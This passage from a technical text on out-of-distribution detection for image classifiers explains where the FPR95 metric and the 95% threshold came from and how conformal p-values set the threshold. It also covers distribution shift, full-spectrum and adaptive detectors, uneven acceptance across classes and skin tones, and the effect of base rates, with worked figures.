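*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses Swin-T, a small transformer, to test twelve scores, including its own, VNS, on OpenOOD's ImageNet sets. The next table gives separate averages for the two near-OOD sets and the three far-OOD sets, along with 2023 results for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K. GEN measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities. RMDS++ is a newer variant of the Mahalanobis score.

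| Score | ResNet-50 (2023): AUROC, near / far | Swin-T (2026): AUROC, near / far | Swin-T (2026): FPR95, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% / 85.2% | 76.8% / 86.3% | 71.1% / 49.2% |
| ASH | 78.2% / 95.7% | 46.5% / 44.6% | 95.0% / 94.7% |
| KNN | 71.1% / 90.2% | – | 73.4% / 37.1% |
| GEN | – | – | 63.6% / 32.6% |
| RMDS++ | – | – | 67.6% / 27.5% |
| VNS | – | – | 56.0% / 28.0% |

VNS had the lowest average FPR95 over all five sets, at 39.2%, because it did best on near-OOD images. RMDS++ was slightly better on far-OOD images. The MSP performed about the same on the ResNet-50 and Swin-T, while ASH was the best of these scores on the ResNet-50 but worse than chance on Swin-T. In 2026, Guglielmo and Masana found that a related method failed in a similar way on a vision transformer.

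OpenOOD v1.5 treats OOD as the positive class. If the 2026 figures follow the same convention, their FPR95 values are not comparable with those from Fi-ImageNet-1k, which treats ID as positive.

On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the lowest FPR95 for a classifier trained with ImageNet labels was 64.4%. It came from a variant of the Mahalanobis score on DINOv3-7B, a model pretrained on LVD-1689M, a collection of about 1.7 billion images. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K alone, the lowest FPR95 was 80.2%. No detector in the comparison, including those that use image-text models, had an FPR95 below 51%.

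### What a pretrained model has already seen

Classes outside the label list are largely new to a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but a pretrained network may have seen them before. In Fi-ImageNet-1k's comparison, five of the eight classifiers with ImageNet labels had also trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-Hard. These five may therefore have already seen SSB-Hard's classes with their correct labels, and perhaps even the same photographs.

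OpenOOD v1.5 would not allow this overlap in OOD training data. It provides no OOD training data for ImageNet-1K, partly because images that don't overlap with the test sets are hard to find. But it evaluates models such as CLIP and DINOv2, whose pretraining data are not subject to that rule.

It is unclear how much the overlap helps. In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K greatly improved detection on NINCO, especially for scores that use features. The improvement was about the same whether or not the NINCO classes overlapped with ImageNet-21K, which suggests that the network learned better features in general. Familiarity may have helped more in Li and colleagues' 2025 results on ImageNet-OOD, which comes entirely from ImageNet-21K, because detection improved sharply while accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed.

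A detector can accept images of a class even if its network saw that class during pretraining. A vision transformer trained to recognise ImageNet-21K's classes labelled 92% of the Galápagos fur seal images as fur seals and 6% as sea lions. Yet the best detector on NINCO accepted 98% of the same images as in-distribution. It used a vision transformer pretrained on the same data and then trained on the thousand ImageNet-1K classes. ImageNet-1K has a label for sea lions but none for fur seals, so this later training put little pressure on the network to distinguish the two.

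More pretraining data did not always help either. In the same 2023 tests, models pretrained on image-text pairs or on a collection of 300 million images had some of the highest accuracies on ImageNet but were surprisingly poor at detection. CLIP without ImageNet training was not competitive on NINCO, although it did well on synthetic images.

Researchers often can't easily establish what a model trained on web-scale data has seen. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge that they did not fully check their transformer's pretraining data for overlap with the OOD classes. *What Remains OOD?* (2026), a benchmark for image-text models, combines pictures from web searches with generated ones. A newly generated picture of a fox cannot have been in the training data, but the model may have learned about foxes from other photographs and captions.

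"Unseen" can mean that a class has no label, that the model never learned about it, or only that the particular picture is new. Under the label-set definition, a class counts as unseen if it has no label. If the model saw foxes in pretraining, a test with foxes measures how well the detector rejects familiar animals that have no label. It gives little information about how the detector would handle a product released after the pretraining data were collected. Testing that would require pictures of things that did not exist at the time.

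## Why 95%, and how the threshold is set

A threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution (ID) images is easy to set because it requires only a held-out sample of ID images and no out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. The developer then knows roughly how many ID images the detector will reject. These are good reasons to fix a percentage, but not to choose 95% in particular. The threshold also does not limit how many OOD images pass. In one experiment from 2017, the same detector accepted 0.2% of one OOD set and 90% of another.

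### Where the figure came from

In 2017, Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature, image change and threshold so that the detector would accept 95% of ID images. They give no reason in their main text for choosing 95%.

For any temperature and size of image change, ID scores alone determine the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images. Liang and colleagues used OOD images to choose the temperature and the size of the change, picking the values that gave the lowest false positive rate at that threshold. They therefore optimised ODIN for the 95% point, as well as reporting results there.

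Other researchers soon adopted the 95% threshold. Later in 2017, Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, reported the share of OOD images rejected when the detector accepts 95% of ID images (TNR@TPR95). In 2018, DeVries and Taylor listed the false positive rate at 95% among the "established metrics" for the task. By 2020, Hsu and colleagues counted TNR@TPR95 as one of the two most widely adopted measures. They interpreted it as simulating an application that must recognise 95% of ID data, but they named no such application. Elsewhere they wrote that the threshold depends on the application or on the rules for computing the measure.

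An almost identical measure already existed in patch matching, a branch of computer vision that tries to decide whether two small pieces of photographs show the same physical point, such as one corner of a building seen from two sides. In January 2015, *LATCH* (2015) reported a "95% error-rate", the percentage of incorrect matches that a method accepts when it finds 95% of the true ones. That December, *Learning Local Image Descriptors with Deep Siamese and Triplet Convolutional Networks* (2015) called the false positive rate at 95% recall FPR95. Its test sets each had 100,000 pairs of patches, half of them matching.

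The documented link between the two fields came after ODIN. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues cited the December 2015 paper and another on image descriptors as sources for their measure, the false positive rate at N% true positive rate. They treated OOD as the positive class, the reverse of ODIN's convention. Liang and colleagues cited no work on patch matching. They may have known the older measure, but their paper gives no evidence that they took the 95% figure from it.

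*Revisiting Binary Local Image Description for Resource Limited Devices* (2021), a paper on patch matching, describes FPR95 as good for checking pairs of patches but far from the best operating point for matching whole images, where non-matching pairs are very numerous and false matches are harmful. For example, two photographs with 1,000 points each have a million possible pairs and at most 1,000 true matches. If all 1,000 exist, a method with an FPR95 of 1% finds 950 of them, along with about 10,000 false ones.

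### Why fix a rate at all

Developers have ID images but rarely a representative sample of the OOD images that will arrive, so a threshold based on ID images alone is often the only one available. It also fixes the expected rate of false rejections in advance. With a 95% threshold, an operator who expects 10,000 ID images a day can plan for about 500 false rejections.

Researchers use a shared rate to compare methods at the same operating point. Any detector can lower its false positive rate by rejecting more ID images, so two false positive rates are hard to compare unless both detectors accept the same share of ID images. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one strict threshold allows clear comparisons among strong detectors. Hsu and colleagues similarly argue that the rejection rate at 95% separates good detectors better than AUROC does, because a high rejection rate is much harder to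 reach. In their 2020 test with a CIFAR-10 network and cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures, the Mahalanobis method and DeConf-C had AUROCs of 96.3% and 98.7%, but rejected 81.2% and 93.4% of the OOD images at the 95% threshold.

These advantages would be the same at 90% or 99%. Hendrycks and colleagues left the percentage open in their definition and used 95% for images but 90% for text. Zhu and colleagues tested both 95% and 99% in 2022, and the best score changed with the percentage. A developer needs to know how much harm each kind of error does before choosing a percentage.

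Sampling error is a reason to avoid very high percentages when ID images are scarce. With 1,000 images, about 50 score below a 95% threshold and only about 10 below a 99% threshold. The share of new ID images that the detector rejects has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points around 5% at the first threshold and 0.3 points around 1% at the second. Relative to the intended rate, the error is more than twice as large at 99%. But the same reasoning would favour 90% over 95%. Five per cent is also a customary significance level in statistics, though Liang and colleagues do not mention this when they introduce their threshold.

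### From held-out scores to a threshold

The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside $n$ ID images that played no part in training the classifier or tuning the score, and compute their scores.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$.
3. Compute $k = \lfloor 0.05\,(n+1) \rfloor$, the whole part of $0.05\,(n+1)$.
4. Use the $k$-th lowest score, $s_{(k)}$, as the threshold $\tau$, and reject every image that scores below it.

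With 1,000 images, $0.05 \times 1{,}001$ is 50.05, so $k$ is 50. If no scores are tied, the detector rejects the 49 held-out images that score below the threshold and accepts the other 951.

The formula uses $n+1$ instead of $n$ because the aim is to control the probability of rejecting the next ID image. The $n$ scores divide the scale into $n+1$ intervals, and the new image's score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Exactly $k$ intervals lie below $s_{(k)}$, so the probability of rejection is $k/(n+1)$, which is at most 5%.

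The difference is noticeable in small samples. For the 20 ID scores used earlier to explain the ROC curve, $k$ is 1 and the threshold is the lowest score, 0.30. A new ID image has a 1 in 21 chance, or 4.8%, of scoring lower. The FPR95 calculation used the second-lowest score, 0.60, as the threshold, and a new ID image has a 2 in 21 chance, or 9.5%, of scoring below that. But the lower threshold accepts nine of the ten OOD images instead of four.

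With fewer than 19 images, $k$ is zero, so this procedure can't set a threshold and the detector has to accept everything. A 99% threshold requires at least 99 images.

Tied scores can only reduce the rejection rate, because the detector accepts every image whose score equals the threshold. In an extreme case where a tenth of all ID images share the lowest possible score, the threshold would usually equal that score, and the detector would reject nothing.

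The procedure uses only the order of the scores, so applying a strictly increasing function to them changes the threshold's value but not the decisions. Converting logits into probabilities with such a function therefore doesn't improve detection. Similarly, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) argue in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that adjusting confidence values with an increasing function does little for a classifier that withholds uncertain labels, because it rarely changes how the images rank.

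### How far the actual rate can stray

The 5% is an average over all the samples a developer might have drawn. In practice, the developer sets the threshold once, from one sample, so it may reject more or less than 5% of future ID images.

Let $F(s)$ be the share of all ID images that score below $s$. If the scores are independent draws without ties, the values $F(s_1), \dots, F(s_n)$ are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The rejected share $R = F(s_{(k)})$ is then the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta distribution:

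$$R \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k), \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{k}{n+1}, \qquad \text{SD}(R) = \sqrt{\frac{k\,(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2\,(n+2)}}$$

The table shows the result for three sample sizes. The range leaves out the most extreme 2.5% of samples at each end. The last column converts this range to false positive rates for a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 and bell-shaped scores of equal spread. The intended false positive rate for this detector is 25%.

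| ID images in the sample | $k$ | Standard deviation of the rejected share | Range of the rejected share | OOD images accepted over that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.1 points | 1.6% to 9.9% | 42% to 15% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.7 points | 3.7% to 6.4% | 29% to 21% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.2 points | 4.6% to 5.4% | 26% to 24% |

A hundred images are enough to compute a threshold, but too few to predict accurately what share of familiar images it will reject. Two developers who follow the same procedure with different samples could get thresholds that reject 2% and 9%. About 44% of samples of this size give a threshold that rejects more than 5%.

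A developer who must reject no more than 5% of ID images can choose a lower threshold. To be at least 95% confident of meeting this limit, the developer would use the second-lowest of 100 scores instead of the fifth-lowest, or the 39th-lowest of 1,000 instead of the 50th-lowest. These thresholds reject 2.0% and 3.9% of ID images on average, so the smaller sample gives a more permissive detector.

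Testing the threshold on new images adds more random variation. If a team sets the threshold with 1,000 images and checks it on another 1,000, the observed rejection rate has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, so a rate of 6% instead of the target 5% would not indicate a fault.

Rabanser and Papernot give a general expression for this kind of error. When a developer estimates a threshold and the resulting accuracy from $n$ validation images, the random error is of the order of

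$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of a larger error. The Beta distribution shrinks at the same pace, with a hundred times as many images reducing the standard deviation to about a tenth. But it gives much tighter figures. One standard bound of the general kind, which covers all thresholds at once, allows an error of 13.6 points for 100 images at 95% confidence.

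### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods use held-out examples to turn almost any score into a decision with a guaranteed error rate. They rank the new image among the held-out ones and express the rank as a p-value:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \le S(x)\}}{n+1}$$

Here, # is the number of held-out images that score no higher than the new one. If 11 out of 1,000 score no higher, the p-value is 12/1,001, or about 1.2%.

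Rejecting every image with a p-value of at most 5% is the same rule as the threshold $s_{(k)}$. An image scores below $s_{(k)}$ exactly when at most $k-1$ held-out scores are as low as its own, which makes its p-value at most $k/(n+1)$. For a new ID image $X$, the guarantee is

$$P\big(p(X) \le \alpha\big) \le \alpha$$

for any chosen level $\alpha$, here 5%. The classifier need not be accurate, and the scores need not follow a bell curve. Even a score that assigned random numbers would satisfy the guarantee, although it would reject no more OOD images than ID ones.

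A p-value of 1.2% means that an ID image would rank this low about 1.2% of the time, not that this image has a 1.2% probability of being in-distribution. The held-out images contain no information about how often OOD images rank this low.

The guarantee averages over held-out samples as well as new images, so the rejection rate for a particular sample can be higher. In the table above, some samples of 100 lead to a rate near 10%. The same threshold applies to all later images, so a developer with an unlucky sample will keep rejecting too many. The guarantee also averages over classes. If ten classes are equally common, a detector can reject 50% of the images in one class and none in the others, and still reject 5% overall.

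### What exchangeability requires

The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the held-out scores and the new score would be equally probable in any order. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank, from lowest to highest. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If the familiar images change after the developer sets the threshold, exchangeability fails and the 5% guarantee no longer applies.

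Training images are unsuitable for setting the threshold even if they come from the same source as future images. DeVries and Taylor observed that large networks trained on small datasets often learn to label every training image correctly. Such a network tends to be more confident on training images than on new ones, which raises the threshold and causes more false rejections. The problem is most obvious with a nearest-neighbour score, because each training image is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero, and a new image has no such match. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless set their 2022 thresholds using training images, so the conformal guarantee does not cover those thresholds.

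Tuning can cause a milder version of the same problem. Hsu and colleagues, for example, tuned their image change on ID validation images. Those images will score slightly better than new ones if the developer also uses them to set the threshold. The effect is probably small, because there were only six candidate values. A developer can avoid it by using separate images for tuning and for setting the threshold.

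The held-out images must also be no more closely related to one another than they are to future images. Suppose a developer holds out 1,000 frames from ten videos. Frames from the same video look alike, so the sample has far less variety than 1,000 separate photographs. A frame from an eleventh video is not exchangeable with these frames, because they have near-duplicates in the sample and it has none. Holding out more videos would help, but more frames from the same ten would not.

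### Fixed in advance, or read off the test

Benchmarks usually compute FPR95 with a threshold set on the ID test images, so the detector accepts 95% of those images by construction. FPR95 computed this way doesn't measure whether a threshold set on an earlier sample would also have accepted 95% of them.

Random sampling makes little difference with large test sets. The rejected share has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points with CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and 0.1 points with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The two practices can differ much more when a developer has only 100 images, or when the test scores are systematically lower than the earlier ones. If every test score fell by the same amount, the FPR95 would not change, because the threshold would fall with the scores. A threshold fixed in advance would reject more images, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution.

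A benchmark can test a threshold properly by setting it on one ID sample and reporting the acceptance rate on another. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) plots results for two methods that withhold uncertain labels, using thresholds computed on a validation set and thresholds computed on the test set itself.

### OOD images at the same threshold

Neither practice limits the number of OOD images that the detector accepts, because the threshold $\tau$ depends only on ID scores. A detector that accepts 95% of ID images could still accept every OOD image if they all score above $\tau$, or none if they all score below it.

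Lee and colleagues' 2017 results come close to both extremes. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to spread its probabilities evenly on pictures of street numbers. At the 95% threshold, the detector rejected 99.8% of the street numbers in the test, but only 9.9% of Tiny ImageNet pictures, 10.5% of scenes from LSUN and 3.3% of Gaussian noise. An ordinary network rejected 13.6%, 14.0% and 2.8% of these last three sets. A developer who tested the detector only on street numbers would expect almost no OOD images to pass.

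The share of OOD images accepted can vary just as much for a detector that has seen none in training. In Hsu and colleagues' 2020 experiment with a network trained on photographs, DeConf-C accepted 86% of photographs, 50% of infographics and 13% of quick drawings of new classes. It accepted no random noise. Newer detectors have the same difficulty, as the 2026 sparse-autoencoder results on SSB-Hard showed.

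A benchmark measures how many OOD images pass, but only for the OOD sets it contains. To limit the number in advance, a developer needs a sample of OOD images and can set the threshold from their scores instead of from the scores of familiar images. With 1,000 OOD images, a detector that accepts only images scoring above the 50th-highest OOD score will accept, on average, at most 5% of further images from the same source. This guarantee does not cover other sources or limit how many familiar images the detector rejects. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues that provides theoretical guarantees for detecting OOD examples, but these assume that a sufficiently powerful detector is already available.

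### A threshold from the classifier's mistakes

DeVries and Taylor proposed a different way to set the threshold in 2018. They noted that papers seldom discussed the choice, although small changes in the threshold sometimes make a large difference. They recommended using the threshold with the lowest detection error if a developer has a few OOD images. If the developer has none, they suggested substituting held-out ID images that the classifier misclassifies, and choosing the threshold that best separates these from the images it classifies correctly.

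They tested this idea with the MSP and with a score of their own, which a network learns during training. An extra output gives a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 for each image. In training, the network can lower $c$ to receive a hint, which moves its probabilities $p_i$ towards the correct answer $y_i$:

$$p_i' = c\,p_i + (1-c)\,y_i$$

Each hint adds a penalty of $-\lambda \log c$ to the loss. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.2, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Without a hint, the training loss is 1.61. Lowering $c$ to 0.5 raises the probability to 0.6 and reduces the total loss, including the penalty, to 0.86. If the correct class already has a probability of 0.95, the same hint increases the loss from 0.05 to 0.37. The network therefore learns to give low confidence to images it is likely to mislabel. The training procedure adjusts $\lambda$ to keep the penalty near a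 fixed budget. It offers hints only half the time so that the network still has to learn difficult cases.

The next table compares three thresholds for CIFAR-10 networks in 2018. The OOD images are a mixture of cropped and resized photographs from Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and iSUN. The first two columns of figures are DeVries and Taylor's detection errors, averaged over five runs. The last column applies the fixed-threshold formula for detection error to their FPR95 values.

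| Network and score | Threshold from OOD images | Threshold from mislabelled ID images | 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, MSP | 11.6% | 11.8% | 23.0% |
| DenseNet, learned confidence | 10.9% | 12.7% | 17.0% |
| Wide ResNet, MSP | 12.4% | 12.5% | 20.6% |
| Wide ResNet, learned confidence | 9.7% | 10.6% | 14.2% |
| VGG13, MSP | 11.7% | 12.3% | 23.3% |
| VGG13, learned confidence | 9.1% | 10.8% | 12.1% |

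Setting the threshold with mislabelled images instead of OOD images increased the error by 0.1 to 1.8 points. The increase was larger for the learned confidence than for the MSP on all three networks, and on the DenseNet the learned confidence went from the better score to the worse one. In every test, the threshold from mislabelled images was higher than the best threshold for OOD images, so the detector was stricter than necessary.

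The threshold from mislabelled images also had a lower detection error than the 95% threshold in all six rows. This measure favours the threshold from mislabelled images, because it weights the two kinds of mistake equally and the 95% rule is not designed to minimise it. The stricter threshold can also reject many more familiar images. For the MSP on the DenseNet, the 95% threshold accepted 40.9% of the OOD images. The other threshold had a detection error of 11.8%, so its two error rates added up to 23.6%, and it accepted at most 23.6% of the OOD images. Because it was stricter, it must have rejected more than 5% of CIFAR-10's own images. Unlike the 95% rule, it does not let the developer choose this rejection rate in advance.

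Accurate classifiers also make few mistakes that can be used to set the threshold. The networks with learned confidence mislabelled between 3.5% and 5.4% of CIFAR-10's test images. At those rates, 1,000 held-out images would include only about 35 to 54 mislabelled ones, and the threshold would depend heavily on them.

The method assumes that OOD images score about as low as the classifier's mistakes. That was roughly true of the photographs in the 2018 tests, but in 2025 Li and colleagues found textures on which every logit-based score performed close to chance. A threshold that catches most of a classifier's mistakes could still accept many such images. The threshold is better suited to catching wrong labels of any kind than to detecting new classes alone, because the ID images that the classifier mislabels are a direct sample of some of the errors to be caught.

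## What a 95% threshold does in use

A threshold that accepts 95% of ID test images keeps that rate in use only while ID images remain similar to the test images. After deployment, cameras, weather and subjects change, and the acceptance rate changes with them. Even if it stays at 95%, most rejections will be false alarms when OOD images are rare. The best acceptance rate depends on how common OOD images are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. For a fairly good detector, it can range from under 60% to over 99%.

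### Familiar images that look different

Suppose the ID scores follow a normal distribution, so that the 95% threshold lies 1.645 standard deviations below their mean. If fog lowers every score by $\delta$ standard deviations, the share of familiar images that the detector accepts becomes

$$\text{TPR} = \Phi(1.645-\delta)$$

A fall of half a standard deviation reduces the rate from 95% to 87%. A full standard deviation reduces it to 74%, and two reduce it to 36%.

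In Averly and Chao's 2023 tests with a ResNet-50, the MSP accepted 93.9% of ImageNetV2 images and 71.6% of ImageNet-R renditions at the 95% threshold. In the normal model, these rates correspond to drops in the mean score of about 0.1 and 1.1 standard deviations.

Some of the extra rejections are useful, because the network mislabelled most of the renditions, but the detector also rejects images that the network labelled correctly. In their 2023 ImageNet-OOD study, Yang and colleagues compared the scores of images from new classes with those of renditions and corrupted photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. All seven detectors ranked many of the correctly labelled images below images of new classes, so a threshold strict enough to reject a large share of the new classes also rejects many correctly labelled renditions and corrupted photographs.

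A developer can lower the threshold until the detector again accepts 95% of ID images, but this may let in more OOD images. For example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 and normally distributed ID and OOD scores of equal spread accepts 25% of OOD images at the original threshold. If the ID scores fall by one standard deviation and the OOD scores don't change, the lowered threshold accepts 63% of OOD images. If fog lowers both groups' scores equally, the lowered threshold still accepts 25%.

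### Full-spectrum detection

In a full-spectrum test, changed images of known classes count as ID, so the 95% threshold has to accept most of them too. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduced three such tests in 2022, and *OpenOOD v1.5* adopted the idea in 2023. One of the 2022 tests uses a small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. Its ID images are 10,000 MNIST test images, 9,298 digits from the USPS dataset, and 26,032 street numbers from SVHN. A detector that accepts 95% of this mixture can reject at most 2,266 images, so it must accept at least 91% of the street numbers, whether or not the network classifies them correctly.

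The table shows how this affected detection of notMNIST, a set of typeface letters that look much like MNIST's digits. SEM is the paper's own score. The style score uses only the general appearance of an image.

| Score (2022) | Only MNIST counts as ID: AUROC / FPR95 | Changed digits also count as ID: AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.8% / 43.1% | 32.5% / over 99.9% |
| ODIN | 89.9% / 37.7% | 29.0% / over 99.9% |
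| Style score | 99.8% / 0.8% | – |
| SEM | 99.5% / 2.6% | 96.7% / 10.9% |

With the street numbers included, MSP and ODIN usually scored the letters higher than the digits they should have accepted. The style score was almost perfect in the ordinary test, although it contains almost no information about which character an image shows. A detector that responds only to appearance can therefore score well in an ordinary test with MNIST.

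SEM tries to remove the effect of appearance by subtraction:

$$S_{\text{SEM}}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

Here $x$ stands for the features near the end of the network, which reflect both content and style. The style features $x_n$ are the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first layer. The method estimates $p(x)$ and $p(x_n)$ with mixtures of bell curves fitted to the training images. If content $x_s$ and style are independent, then $p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$, so subtracting $\log p(x_n)$ from $\log p(x)$ leaves $\log p(x_s)$.

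Suppose an ordinary digit has $\log p(x)=-10$ and $\log p(x_n)=-4$, a street number has −18 and −12, and a typeface letter has −16 and −4. The letter looks more familiar than the street number if judged by $\log p(x)$ alone. SEM gives the ordinary digit and the street number −6 and the letter −12, so a threshold between these values accepts the first two and rejects the letter.

The paper's comparisons suggest that the subtraction explains only part of SEM's success. On the two near-OOD sets, the average full-spectrum AUROC was 88.5% for SEM, 87.3% for SEM without the subtraction, and 36.1% for the MSP, so most of the advantage over the MSP came from modelling the later features. The subtraction helped more with far-OOD images, where it raised the AUROC from 60.8% to 69.7%.

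Ignoring style makes detection worse when style is what distinguishes an OOD image from the ID data. In the ordinary MNIST test, SEM wrongly accepted 90.7% of texture photographs at the 95% threshold, whereas the MSP accepted 2.4%. SEM's advantage was also small when the training images were more varied. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, its near-OOD AUROC was 75.7%, about three points above the best older score's, and its FPR95 was four points worse than the energy score's.

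A 2022 test with chest X-rays shows both effects. The network learned to recognise COVID-19 from images collected in the Valencia region, and the detector also had to accept X-rays from two other sources. At the 95% threshold, SEM accepted 2.2% of CT scans and 14.5% of bone X-rays, while the MSP accepted 99.8% and 97.0%. But SEM accepted 85.6% of CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles. A hospital could catch many of these with a separate check on image type, such as the domain filter proposed by Yang, Kar and colleagues.

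### A detector that adapts during use

Full-spectrum tests still use a fixed scoring function. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, propose a detector, DART, that adjusts its score as images arrive. They assume that familiar and unfamiliar images in the same batch come from the same surroundings, so fog or a faulty sensor affects both. DART needs neither labels nor training images and works as follows:

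1. In the first batch, it computes the MSP of every image and splits the batch into two groups. The cut-off comes from Otsu's method, which maximises the variance between the groups.
2. It averages the features of each group. The two averages, called prototypes, represent ID and OOD images.
3. It scores each image in the next batch by its distances to the two prototypes, splits the batch again with Otsu's method and sets outliers aside.
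4. It moves each prototype part of the way towards the average of its new group, then repeats steps 3 and 4 for every later batch.

With distances $d_{\text{ID}}$ and $d_{\text{OOD}}$ to the two prototypes, the score is

$$S(x) = \frac{d_{\text{OOD}}}{d_{\text{ID}}+d_{\text{OOD}}}$$

An image at a distance of 3 from the ID prototype and 7 from the OOD prototype scores 0.7. DART averages such scores over several layers because blur and noise damage different layers. If the first split is poor, the prototypes can end up reversed, with ID images around the OOD prototype. Every tenth batch, DART therefore compares both prototypes with the average of the images that have a high MSP, and swaps the two prototypes if they appear reversed.

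The next table gives average results on five OOD sets for a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In the last column, both ID and OOD images have one of 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, snow or blur, at the highest strength.

| Score (2026) | Clean images: AUROC / FPR95 | Corrupted images: AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% / 44.6% | 72.8% / 71.6% |
| ODIN | 81.9% / 60.8% | 80.0% / 59.3% |
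| Nearest neighbours | 75.9% / 84.8% | 37.8% / 95.6% |
| ViM | 87.6% / 56.6% | 30.3% / 97.3% |
| DART | 96.1% / 16.0% | 89.1% / 19.2% |

ViM and the nearest-neighbour score compare new images with stored information about the training images, and corruption made both worse than chance. DART's advantage was much smaller with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. Its FPR95 on corrupted images was then 52.7%, compared with 54.4% for OODD, which also adapts during use, and OODD had the higher AUROC.

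Another test mixed clean and noisy images in each batch, so the detector had to accept known classes in both forms, as in a full-spectrum test. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, DART had an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 83.5% for GradNorm, the next best method, and 67.4% for the MSP.

These tests favour DART in two ways. Each batch held 100 ID and 100 OOD images, and in the main tests all the OOD images in a batch came from one dataset, so they formed a group that was easy to find. When Lee and colleagues mixed all five OOD sets, the AUROC dropped to 68.1%. If only 1% of images are OOD, a batch of 200 contains two on average, and a method that always makes two groups may split the ID images instead. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that severe imbalance can make the prototypes unstable, but report that DART still worked with 1% OOD images after a special initialisation.

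An operator also couldn't set the thresholds behind the FPR95 figures, because the researchers computed each figure within a single batch, using the true ID and OOD labels. An operator doesn't have those labels, and the cut-off from Otsu's method does not guarantee that the detector accepts a fixed share of ID images.

### Uneven acceptance

The 95% rate is an average over all familiar images, so a rare class barely affects it. If a class makes up 1% of familiar images, the detector could reject every image of that class and about 4% of the others, and still accept 95% of familiar images overall.

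Small samples make it hard to find a class whose acceptance rate is well below 95%. Suppose the true rate for one class is 80% and the developer has 20 test images of it. In about 7% of such samples, the detector rejects at most one image, so the measured rate is 95% or higher. Setting a separate threshold for each predicted label only partly helps. It fixes the acceptance rate among images the classifier labels "cat", but the classifier labels some cats "dog", and the detector then applies the dog threshold to them.

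The same problem can affect groups of people. Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, tested detectors on a skin disease classifier. They estimated skin tone from the colour of healthy skin in each image and compared results for light, intermediate and dark skin. The detectors were better at flagging OOD images when the skin was darker, probably because the training data contained few images of darker skin.

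This may be because the detectors treated dark skin itself as unfamiliar. If so, they would also reject more ID images of patients with dark skin, but the overall rate would barely change because these patients are rare in the data. The comparison does not establish this directly, because it measured the detection of OOD images.

*CAMEO* (2026), a more recent system for skin images, scores each image by how well 64 main directions in the training features can reconstruct the image's own features. Familiar images score near 1. The threshold follows the usual 95% rule and is set at 0.9426, the 5th percentile of scores in a validation set. According to *CAMEO*, this guarantees that at least 95% of in-domain images are classified as ID. For new patients, this holds only on average and only if they resemble the validation patients, and it is not guaranteed for each skin tone separately.

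### When OOD images are rare

Benchmarks often contain as many OOD images as ID images, or more, but a deployed classifier may receive very few. Suppose 10,000 images arrive and 1% of them are OOD. A detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 30% produces these results:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 ID images | 9,405 | 495 |
| 100 OOD images | 30 | 70 |

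The detector rejects 565 images, but only 70 of them (about 12%) are OOD, so a person who reviews the rejected images will mostly see familiar ones. The other 30 OOD images get a known label.

At the same threshold, most rejections would be wrong even with a better score. A detector that caught all 100 OOD images would still reject 495 familiar ones, so only 17% of its rejections would be correct. If it caught 70 OOD images, as before, it would have to accept 99.3% of familiar images for half of its rejections to be correct.

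If $\pi$ is the base rate, the share of incoming images that are OOD, the share of rejections that are right is

$$\frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FPR})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FPR}) + (1-\pi)(1-\text{TPR})}$$

The table applies this formula to the same detector at four base rates.

| Base rate | ID images rejected, per 10,000 images | OOD images rejected | Share of rejections that are right | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
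| 0.1% | about 500 | 7 | 1.4% | 3 |
| 1% | 495 | 70 | 12% | 30 |
| 10% | 450 | 700 | 61% | 300 |
| 50% | 250 | 3,500 | 93% | 1,500 |

The precision for accepted images is much higher, mostly because OOD images are rare. When 1% of images are OOD, 99.7% of the accepted images are ID, but 99% would be ID with no detector.

Changes in appearance add to the false alarms. If a tenth of the familiar images are foggy and their scores are one standard deviation lower, the detector rejects about 26% of the foggy images. Total false alarms then rise from 495 to about 700.

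An operator cannot easily tell from the number of rejections what has changed. If the base rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the expected number of rejections rises from 565 to 630. A fall of 0.06 standard deviations in all the ID scores would have the same effect.

### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

A developer who can estimate the base rate and the cost of each mistake can choose the threshold directly. Let wrongly rejecting an ID image cost 1 unit and wrongly accepting an OOD image cost $C$ units more than rejecting it. The expected cost per image at threshold $\tau$ is

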